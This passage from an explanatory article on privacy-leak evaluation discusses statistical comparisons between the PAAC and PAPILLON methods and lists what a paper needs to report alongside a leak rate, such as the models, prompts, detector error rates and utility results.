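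Yuan and colleagues made 24 such comparisons across three benchmarks, and PAAC was clearly better in 19 and clearly worse in none. If there were no real differences, about one of the 24 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The overall pattern is convincing, but a single interval that barely excludes zero is weaker evidence.

### What to report with a leak rate

Readers can compare two leak rates only if they know how the researchers produced each one. The differences between the PAPILLON results suggest what a paper needs to include:

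- The exact local model and the full prompt, with the data and remote model used for tuning.
- The rule for listing private attributes, the average number per task, and whether the task needs them.
- The text that the detector searched, including later messages and tool calls.
- The detector and its error rates on text from the systems under test.
- The formula for the leak rate, with counts for each task so that others can calculate a different one.
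- Utility on the same tasks, with results for the local model alone and for the remote model with the full request.
- The number of tasks and runs, with an interval that reflects both.
- Any changes to rival methods, and any overlap between the tuning and test data.

A paper can state many of the conditions behind a leak rate in one sentence. For example, with Llama 3.2 3B and its released prompt, PAPILLON sent GPT-4o an average of 26.3% of 1,463 listed identifiers, word for word, in three runs on 600 PUPA requests. A reader who sees 7.5% elsewhere can then check which of those conditions changed.
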